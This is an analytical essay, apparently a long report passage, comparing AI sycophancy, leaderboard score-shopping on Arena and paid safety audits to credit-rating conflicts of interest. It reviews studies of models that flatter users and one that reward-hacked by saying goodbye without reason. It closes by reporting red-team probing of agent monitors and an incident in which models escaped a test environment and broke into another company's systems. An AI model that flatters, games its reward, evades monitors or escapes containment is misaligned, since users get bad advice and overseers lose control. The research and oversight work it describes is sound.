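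OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But HH had also done well on daily return visits, which reflect more than a user's first impression. People may keep coming back to an assistant because it flatters them. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would help only if the measure reflected users' losses from bad advice.

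OpenAI's expert testers were less impressed. The company calls their work "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge whether it behaves as intended. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the Times that HH had felt off to them because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says, more mildly, that some testers felt the model was slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, the company launched the model because it gave more weight to good test scores and happy users than to a few people's impressions. OpenAI has since said this was "the wrong call".

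### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In its two statements, OpenAI promised to:

- treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
- add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its other tests;
- give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release;
- steer models away from sycophancy through training and system prompts;
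- let users choose between different personalities;
- announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

The best-documented change came in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy in realistic conversations and used the score as a reward signal in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early public use, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

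The figures from public use are more persuasive, because they come from a random sample of real answers and do not depend on whether users liked those answers. But OpenAI did not say in the card who or what assigned the scores. If the same automated grader guided the training and measured the result, GPT-5 could have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery the grader detects. Users' preferences still help train the router, which chooses the GPT-5 model that answers each request.

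Some users disliked the change and found GPT-5 cold. Their backlash led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, as Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune. By late November, customers could choose personalities such as "candid" or "friendly", which fulfilled one of the promises. A friendly assistant can still give accurate verdicts, but if a personality also makes the verdicts more lenient, users can choose leniency much as issuers do when they pick a rating agency.

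The commercial pressure also continued. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that in December Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and a top place on LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. The memo is evidence of what OpenAI's management wanted, but not of how the company then trained its models.

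OpenAI has since developed a better kind of release test, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The company takes recent conversations, removes the assistant's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. An AI grader then checks the replacements for unwanted behaviour. Unlike an A/B test, this measures what the model does, whether or not users approve. OpenAI tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations, and its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

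This method might have caught HH, because it includes an automated audit that searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has listed in advance. OpenAI found that the audit would have revealed one new fault in GPT-5.1 before release. But the forecasts cover only faults for which OpenAI has written grading instructions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues list the 20 behaviours they tracked. Two are related to sycophancy (encouraging unhealthy emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions), but sycophancy itself is not on the list. The forecast for emotional reliance was also poor. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would encourage it in 10.6 of every 100,000 answers, slightly below the 12.6 recorded for GPT-5.2, but the actual rate was 32.1. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation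 and the live product, which engineers may be able to fix. The study covered only the slower "Thinking" models, not the fastest successors to GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) has no section on sycophancy. It reports tests in which an AI plays a vulnerable user over a long conversation. The main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance in 95.3% of its answers, compared with 91.5% for GPT-5.5. On mental health, the figure rose from 82.0% to 99.1%. These tests are important, but a model could pass both and still call a weak business plan excellent. OpenAI may be testing for that privately, but without a published score, outsiders cannot tell whether the improvement in GPT-5 lasted.

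The promise to block launches is even harder to check, because companies rarely announce a release they decided against. It is also the promise that mattered most in April 2025, when the people making the decision had heard the testers' doubts.

### Meta's experiment with love reactions

OpenAI's diagnosis is plausible, and the company had little reason to invent an account that reflected badly on its own decision. Employees gave the Times a similar explanation, saying that staff had examined what went into HH and found too much weight on conversations users liked. But the update changed several things at once, and OpenAI has not published a comparison with a version that lacked only the new signal. Its account therefore does not show how much flattery the thumbs-up data caused.

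*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Meta that isolates this kind of effect. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could press and hold an answer to give it a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. About one answer in 1,000 received one. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs-up because hearts better predicted which new users would still be active 8 to 14 days after their first day. When the share of a user's first-day answers that received a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Someone who already likes the chatbot will probably both give hearts and keep using it, so this does not mean that hearts make people stay.

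The researchers collected a million answers, some with hearts and some without, and trained a reward model to estimate the chance that an answer would get a heart. Answers with hearts made up 10% of the set, a far higher share than in normal use, so that the model had enough to learn from. Given one answer with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time.

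The reward model gave its highest scores to warm, encouraging answers, often ones that said goodbye. It tended to score refusals low even when the assistant was right to refuse, because users seldom like being refused. It was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Users gave hearts to answers they believed were correct, but the model learned their preferences in tone much better than their judgments of fact.

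Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama model, Meta's own family of language models. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, as judged by hired annotators, and 0.3 on safety. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned users to the versions and compared them on at least a million requests each. The helpfulness and safety figures below come from separate tests before release:

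| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Answers containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

Because hearts are so rare, the 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million answers, but it is still far too large to be chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain. The researchers calculated a 3.4% probability of a difference that large arising by chance, but they treated every request as independent. One user can send many requests and give many hearts, so the true uncertainty is greater.

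The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

The model also learned to end conversations. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, probably because people often close a pleasant chat with one. The version with the heaviest weighting sometimes said goodbye without reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it wished them well and said goodbye each time. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, raising the score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

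They saw such repetition only in the most heavily weighted version, and concluded that a weight of 0.1 was a healthy balance. But at that weight the share of answers containing "bye" had almost tripled, and the assistant was asking about half as many follow-up questions as before. So most of the shift towards ending conversations had happened at a weight where no one reading the transcripts saw it as a fault.

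HH had the opposite fault, since it did too much to keep people talking. Both companies rewarded approval, but users gave it through different buttons and at different moments. Training on users' reactions reinforces whatever behavior happens to accompany approval, which may be praise, a cheerful tone or a goodbye. A developer that tests only for flattery could miss the other behaviors.

The fall in helpfulness seems to have been modest. Han and colleagues put it at 16% for the heaviest weighting, but the scores have an arbitrary zero point, so only differences between them are meaningful, not percentages. For that weighting, the gap was 0.25. A rough conversion of the average scores, using the usual formula, implies that annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time. For the lighter weighting, the figure is about 52%.

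A developer can weaken a safeguard by adding another reward, even if the safeguard's own weight doesn't change. When the researchers added a weight of 0.3 for hearts, the weight on helpfulness stayed at 0.7, but its share of the total fell from 70% to 54%. They explain the loss in much the same way, as the result of optimising for more things at once. OpenAI described something similar when it said the new feedback had weakened its main signal.

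Meta's experiment is better evidence that rewarding approval changes an assistant's behaviour than OpenAI's account is, because Meta varied only the weight. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because the researchers did not measure whether the advice became less accurate. The annotators' helpfulness scores would reflect some errors, but also clarity and completeness. Many of the conversations where hearts increased most contained no verdict that could be right or wrong. A direct test would give all three versions the same flawed business plans and count how often each one pointed out the flaws.

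### Approval as a condition of release

Han and colleagues also used their reward model to predict how users would respond to a new assistant. They scored the answers that ten earlier versions, none trained directly to earn hearts, gave to the same 10,000 requests. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tried those versions on users. They therefore suggest using the score to block any release predicted to earn fewer hearts. They would combine it with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because the score alone mainly measures a positive tone.

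Those other checks would stop some bad models, but they would not remove the rule's bias. A more candid assistant that got fewer hearts would fail, while a more flattering one would pass unless its flattery failed the other checks. If every new version had to get at least as many hearts as the last, the standard could rise but never fall. GPT-5 might never have been released under such a rule, because it was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and enough users objected that OpenAI brought the old model back.

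## Does user approval teach AI systems to flatter?

The comparison between AI assistants and rating agencies holds only if people reward assistants for flattering them and training on those rewards makes the assistants flatter more. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues, is the usual source for both claims. The researchers found sycophancy in five AI assistants and looked for its cause in data on which answers people preferred. People tended to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs. When the researchers optimised Claude 2 more strongly against a model of such preferences, some forms of sycophancy increased.

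Yang, Zehr and colleagues complain in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) that later papers often repeated this explanation without testing it. Several groups tested parts of it in 2026, and most found a weaker or less direct link.

### What people reward in a conversation

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 800 people to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with an AI model for eight rounds. Some talked to a model that endorsed what they had done, and others to one that disapproved. Compared with the second group, the first were more convinced that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the answers about 9% higher, trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

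In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves as the person whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be at fault in a quarrel. The effect on how right they felt was even larger. Participants trusted the advice less when they were told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much.

Because these experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, they cannot show whether people were rewarding flattery or punishing criticism. Cheng and colleagues also tested neutral answers, but people often read them as endorsement. If people reward flattery without limit, training on their approval will keep making an assistant more flattering. But if they mainly punish criticism, training will make the assistant less critical only until it stops criticizing them.

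Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, came closer to separating the two by comparing four versions of one model. One had no special instructions, and the others had instructions to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic or to be strongly sycophantic. In a test where a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the one with no special instructions 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

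Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss public policy with one of the versions, and 198 others each get feedback from one on emails they had written. People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. With only about 50 people per version in each study, a small preference for extra flattery could have gone undetected.

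A much larger experiment found no such preference. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,510 people talk through decisions with an ordinary chatbot and with one given an extra instruction to make them feel confident in whichever way they were leaning. On five-point scales, people rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, although that difference could be due to chance. Participants, who did not know which model they were using, preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, whose admirers had protested when OpenAI replaced it.

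These results are more compatible than they first appear, because the endorsing model in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment took people's side about as often as commercial assistants do. People therefore seem to prefer assistants like today's to more critical ones, but not to want even more flattering ones. This matches the earlier example, in which approval rises with flattery up to a point and then levels off. At that point, a developer that trains on approval would gain little by adding flattery but would lose approval by removing it.

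Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but the imbalance did not clearly grow after 2024. Flattery may therefore have levelled off in practice too, at least for this kind of question. It could level off later when people care more about being told they are right, such as in a quarrel with a friend or when showing someone their first novel.

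### Flattering advice can still improve a decision

Conlon and Schwardmann mainly wanted to know whether sycophantic advice pushes people further in the direction they already favour. Each participant faced 10 decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or how to divide money between savings and an investment fund. They first said which way they were leaning. Then they either talked to a chatbot for about three minutes or went straight to the decision.

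The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. But on average it moved people away from that leaning. Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

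This is probably because people had not considered some of the chatbot's other arguments. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot reduced their errors by 0.12 standard deviations. In the more sycophantic version, 77% of the arguments supported the user, and the gap stayed about as wide as without a chat. That version also seems to have reduced errors less and made people more certain of their choices.

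An adviser can therefore flatter people and still be better than no adviser, much as inflated ratings can still rank borrowers in roughly the right order. Cheng and colleagues had no comparison group that thought about their quarrels without AI, so the two studies do not contradict each other on this point. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a chatbot less sycophantic than the ordinary one, and such a chatbot might have helped people more.

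They warn that flattery may do more harm when a decision involves people's identity or self-image. None of their 30 tasks asked participants to judge their own work or conduct. For politics, which is closer to people's identity, they cite Rathje and colleagues, who found that openly sycophantic models sometimes shifted people's attitudes but standard models did not.

### Who judged the preference data

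Ratings given after a conversation show what people like, but developers train mainly on choices between answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines three public collections of such choices. In Chatbot Arena, users put their own questions to two models and vote for the better answer. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Community Alignment, a project designed to study differences in values, annotators in five countries compare four answers at a time.

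The researchers, who work at Meta, used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. They then subtracted the share of comparisons in which people chose the less agreeable answer from the share in which they chose the more agreeable one. A positive margin, in percentage points, means that people favoured agreement:

| User's claim | Chatbot Arena (users) | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers playing the user) | Community Alignment (annotators) |
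|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +7.9 | +8.6 | −1.5 |
| Low stakes | +7.8 | +12.5 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +16.3 | +2.9 | +1.8 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak. In many comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. In the rest, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in Community Alignment. Some of this preference is harmless, because people should favour agreement when the user is right.

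The results are more worrying for invalid moral and interpersonal claims, such as the claim that a negligent landlord deserves a campaign of fake reviews. Chatbot Arena's users favoured agreement with such claims by 23.4 points. Crowdworkers playing the user favoured it by only 3.4 points, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured disagreement. When the stakes were high, Arena users' preference for agreement was stronger and the crowdworkers' was weaker.

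We would expect this from the comparison with ratings. Someone in a real quarrel may want to hear that they are right, while a crowdworker playing that role can judge the quarrel from outside. If so, having more to lose does not by itself make users reward frank answers.

But comparing the three collections doesn't isolate the effect of who judges, because the questions, the answers and the instructions to the people choosing also differed. Chatbot Arena usually compares two different models, so a voter may prefer the more agreeable answer because it is also better written.

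Some of the figures may also be imprecise, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues report every category of claim with more than 100 comparisons, and with only 100 the margin of error would be roughly 14 points either way. The difference between users and crowdworkers also varies by category. It is close to zero for unverifiable claims about the user's own actions or work, the category closest to a business plan.

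Three of the paper's authors also helped create Community Alignment, the collection with the smallest preference for agreement. But two other AI graders also ranked it lowest on that measure.

### How training can enlarge a small preference

Even a weak preference in the data can have a large effect on an assistant. Suppose two answers differ only in that one agrees with the user, and people choose that one 59% of the time. By the usual formula for reward models, it will score ln(0.59/0.41), or 0.36 points, higher than the other.

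How much more common the agreeing answer then becomes depends on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. Full training multiplies the answer's odds by e^(0.36/β). An assistant that originally agreed half the time would agree 59% of the time if β were 1, and 97% of the time if β were 0.1. Real training may stop earlier, and rewards for accuracy may pull the other way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of this kind of amplification. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

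Developers can also accidentally reward flattery without using any user feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 admirable qualities that they thought were likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had an AI model write grading instructions for them. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained some copies of a small Llama model with an AI grader that followed these instructions, and other copies with instructions that rewarded the opposite qualities.

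When given messages designed to tempt them into agreeing inappropriately, the copies rewarded for the admirable qualities did so 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the copies rewarded for the opposites and 37.9% for one trained with neutral instructions. The difference is small, and 20 qualities picked at random had mixed effects, but the gap was still growing when training stopped. If an AI grader replaces users, the people being assessed no longer determine the reward, but the grader may favour agreement too.

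### Sycophancy before preference training

If people's preferences were the main source of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic when developers train on those preferences. Yang and colleagues checked this in three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had published versions from successive stages of training. They tested whether each version abandoned correct answers when a user objected, agreed with opinions the user stated, and validated or avoided challenging people who asked for personal advice. The average rates across the three models were:

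| Behaviour | After pre-training | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| Validates the user or avoids a challenge | 47% | 78% | 79% |

In nine comparisons (three models on three tests), preference training raised sycophancy in four, by 4.2 percentage points on average. It lowered sycophancy in four and left it unchanged in one, so the average change across all nine was only about 0.3 points. Fine-tuning on sample answers had much larger effects, especially on validation.

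Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern in each model's internal activity linked to sycophancy, and measured how strongly different training examples produced it. Fine-tuning and preference examples produced it to a broadly similar degree. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, which may be why fine-tuning mattered more.

Another study of training stages helps explain why researchers disagree about where sycophancy begins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions. It measured both how far a user's claim shifted a model's answer and how firmly the model had held that answer beforehand.

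Suppose one model favours its own answer over the user's by 3 to 1, and another does so by 20 to 1. If the user's claim multiplies the odds of the user's answer by five, the first model switches and the second does not, even though the claim shifted both models' odds by the same factor. A test that counts only switches will make the second model look less sycophantic.

Yao and colleagues found that pre-trained models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, already deferred to claims within a question. They gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. But when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most pre-trained models kept their answers, while every version with further training abandoned its answer more often. In Tülu 3, this behaviour was already at its strongest after fine-tuning.

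Both studies found that much of the sycophancy appears before preference training, and that preference training has mixed effects. In both, it made Tülu 3 less likely to give way when a user objected and OLMo more likely to, although the studies tested different generations of OLMo.

Two studies disagree about pre-trained models. Yang and colleagues found that these models abandoned correct answers more often than later versions did, while Yao and colleagues found that they mostly kept them. Yang and colleagues used increasingly elaborate objections and let the models answer freely. Models with no training in conversation may have handled this poorly, so their high rate is not necessarily evidence of flattery.

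These results make preference training an unlikely main source of sycophancy in small open models, but they do not rule out people's approval as a cause. A sizable part of the fine-tuning data came from leading commercial models that had already been trained on preferences, so the open models could have learned to flatter from models that learned it from people. In the preference data for all three models, the preferred answers also scored higher than the rejected ones on Yang and colleagues' internal measure of sycophancy.

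The developers of these models also did not train them on live reactions from users. The studies therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a company gives extra weight to a thumbs-up from the person whose plan the assistant has just judged.

### Knowing what the user wants to hear

An assistant can also become more sycophantic without further training when it has more information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models about 3,300 messages designed to get them to endorse a doubtful claim. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

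A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone does not explain the increase. In Prendergast's model, a yes-man needs to know what the boss thinks before he can agree with it, and a profile may give an assistant clues to what the user thinks. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers invented the people and wrote the messages to suit them.

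This is another possible explanation for some of the flattery in the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, which also changed how the model used memory. A developer that removed users' reactions from training would still have to address any flattery that results from the information the assistant has about them.

### What users' approval can explain

People reward assistants for taking their side instead of criticising them, at least in conversations about their own quarrels. Rewarding an assistant for winning that approval changes how it behaves, as in Meta's experiment with hearts. The assistant's verdicts may also have become kinder. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

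Training on users' reactions can therefore probably make an assistant's verdicts too favourable. But none of these experiments trained an assistant on users' reactions and then tested whether it inflated its verdicts on users' own work. Little evidence supports the stronger claims that approval causes most sycophancy or that users will keep rewarding more of it.

Researchers could run an AI equivalent of the 1974 comparison between S&P and Moody's by training two copies of the same assistant on the same set of paired answers assessing people's plans and work. One copy would learn from the choices of the people who had asked for the assessments, and the other from the choices of strangers with no stake in the plans or work. Researchers could then give both copies new work of known quality and see which overrated it more.

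## AI leaderboards and audits paid for by AI companies

Like a bond issuer, an AI company releasing a model is the party being assessed, and it wants outsiders to confirm that the model is good and safe. The best-known outside judge is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), which ranks models by users' votes and also sells evaluations to the models' developers. Other organisations assess safety, usually on terms negotiated with the developer.

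### How Arena ranks models

A visitor to Arena's website types a request and receives answers from two unnamed models chosen by the platform. The visitor votes for one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and sees the models' names only after voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that hiding the names prevents people from judging a model by its reputation.

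Arena turns the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that developers use for reward models. A win against a strong model counts for more than a win against a weak one, and Arena can rank two models that have never been compared directly by using their results against others. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means that voters are expected to prefer the higher-ranked model's answer about 64% of the time, ignoring ties, while a 20-point lead means about 53%.

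### Meta's 27 private versions

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that some AI companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on Arena under code names, then published the score of only one. They collected about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025 and used the anonymous models' answers about their identity to work out who had made each one. In March they found 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Meta's total was 43 including Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google had 10 over the three months, and no academic laboratory had any. The paper's later abstract adds that the one model version published after 27 tests took second place.

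Testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best score is rating shopping even if every vote is honest, because a score based on a limited number of votes depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

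A score from 1,000 votes, the fewest Arena accepts, has a standard error of roughly 11 points. If a company tested 27 identical copies of a model and published the best score, that score would be about 22 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggests a larger gain, but they report it inconsistently, as about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from 10 in another. Many of them also have a stake in the matter because they work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seldom appeared there.

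### Arena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores varied. It estimated the true gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It argued that even this soon disappears, because people keep voting after a model's release and these new votes did not affect the company's choice.

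A gain of 11 points from luck alone is plausible, since the calculation for identical copies gives about 14 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. But different versions of a model also differ in how much people like them. Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck adds an error of 11 points to each. The best of 27 will score about 46 points above the average version. About 11 of those points are luck and would disappear with fresh votes, but the other 35 would remain however many people vote. So Arena could be right about how much luck adds, and its critics could still be right that testing many versions raises a company's score substantially.

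LMArena regards the lasting part of the gain as a benefit because the tests help companies find their best models. That is fair if voters prefer better answers, but they also tend to favour answers that agree with them. A company choosing among 27 versions may therefore pick the one that pleases voters rather than the most accurate. This is more like an arranger reshaping a CDO until it got the desired rating than an issuer collecting opinions on a finished bond.

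Fresh votes also help only if they concern the model that people can use. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please human voters. More votes on that entry would have made its score more precise, but would not have measured the publicly released version. Arena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and added the released version to the leaderboard.

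### The new rules

In its reply, LMArena promised to mark a score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the company had tested more than 10 versions at once. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is broader but vaguer. Arena labels any model that a company tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until it has "enough" fresh votes. A company that offers a model early on Arena must also confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model if the two differ.

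The label is useful, but it may not last long enough. If Arena combines old and new votes, a score based on 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones would still contain about 60% of the original luck. Scoring the released model only on new votes would remove that luck. The label's timing is also a problem, because AI companies often cite Arena's rankings when they announce a model, before many people have voted on the released version.

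Companies may still test several versions privately and withdraw one before its score settles. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and limit private tests, for example to three versions at a time. If every score were published, readers could see how many versions a company had tried and how much their scores varied, though the company could still release the version users liked best.

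Readers would still have to decide how much to discount the winner's score. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions may need the same statistical correction as only 5 to 19 unrelated ones. Related versions tend to get the same questions right, so the company benefits less from luck when it picks the best one. However, this calculation is for leaderboards with fixed questions. On Arena, different people put different requests to each version, so even identical copies can score differently by chance, as Cohere's did. Similarity should therefore reduce the correction less there.

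Small leads can be unreliable even without selection. Yang and Chen also examined 394 cases on a fixed-question leaderboard in which one company's model ranked just above another's. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even before any correction for hidden tests.

Private testing also gives companies data they can use to train for the leaderboard, because Arena shares conversations from the tests with them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to human votes. The result is still a reason to doubt that a rising score always means a better model.

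### Arena's paying customers

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and became a company in April 2025. That September it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Customers get a detailed analysis of how Arena's users judged their models, with samples of the feedback. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported in June that annualised revenue had reached $100 million, up from $30 million in December. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

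When it launched the service, LMArena promised to evaluate all models by the same method, regardless of its commercial interest in them. It also promised to reserve a sizable part of its testing for publicly available and open-source models, keep publishing important data, and offer flexible prices to non-profit institutions. Its scoring code is public, so outsiders can repeat some of the calculations with the votes it releases.

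No published study appears to have tested whether paying Arena changes a model's ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* could not test this, because its data end about five months before the paid service began. It did find unequal treatment of AI companies. Individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that any company may test private versions of its models if there is capacity.

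Arena is less able than a rating agency to favour a particular client, because users cast the votes. Any favouritism would probably work through the rules, such as how many versions a company may test, how often each model appears and when Arena retires it. Even if Arena applied the same rules to everyone, it would still have a commercial interest in them, because customers pay according to how much they use the service. If that use includes testing unreleased versions, Arena loses money by limiting the tests.

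Researchers could look for favouritism much as Baghai and Becker did with Indian rating agencies. They could compare a model's rank on Arena with its rank on a leaderboard that the model's maker does not pay, and see whether the gap is larger for models made by Arena's customers. Arena would first have to disclose who its customers are and what they pay.

### Safety auditors and who could pay them

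Arena's voters need to see only a model's answers, but checking whether a company protects its models from theft, or notices when they misbehave, requires access to internal records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that private auditors do these checks at the leading AI companies. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties to those companies, and people to wait before moving between jobs at auditors and AI companies. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable auditor.

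They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that leave them less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, they want a body that can withdraw auditors' accreditation, and published assessments of audit quality funded by AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers. Those assessments could work like Gujarat's back-checks if the assessors repeated some of the auditors' tests, which would catch much more than only reading the reports. Some of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits, but the safeguards would also restrict those organisations.

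Insurers could pay for audits. An insurer that covers an AI company's liabilities has reason to want a frank audit, because it pays if the auditor misses a danger. Unlike the life insurers that wanted generous credit ratings, it would gain nothing from leniency unless its required capital depended on the audit. However, it would care only about the harms its policy covered. Some insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly.

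A compulsory levy on AI companies could pay for audits of harms that no insurer covers. A regulator could pool the money and assign auditors at random, as in the Gujarat experiment. But Gujarat had many plants to audit, whereas only a few companies build the most advanced models. An auditor would soon be assigned to the same company again and might want to stay on good terms with it. The regulator would also need enough expertise to recognise poor audits. A levy would therefore make auditors' future income depend less on favourable reports, but might not end that dependence.

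Illinois lawmakers have chosen something closer to issuer-pays. The state's SB 315 requires large AI developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). As in the bond market, the requirement guarantees auditors some business but lets each developer choose among them.

A company that hires its own auditor may also decide which findings the public sees, and then even a frank audit is of limited use to outsiders. *Outsider Oversight* cites the consultancy ORCAA's audit of the hiring-software company HireVue, in which HireVue managed the publication of the results.

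### Access on the company's terms

A safety evaluator can test a released model without its maker's help, just as a rating agency can judge a company that has not hired it. But the evaluator needs the maker's permission to examine unreleased models, internal records or the systems that monitor AI agents. An evaluator that takes no money from a company may still fear losing this access.

Charnock and colleagues describe two early cases. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly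 examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

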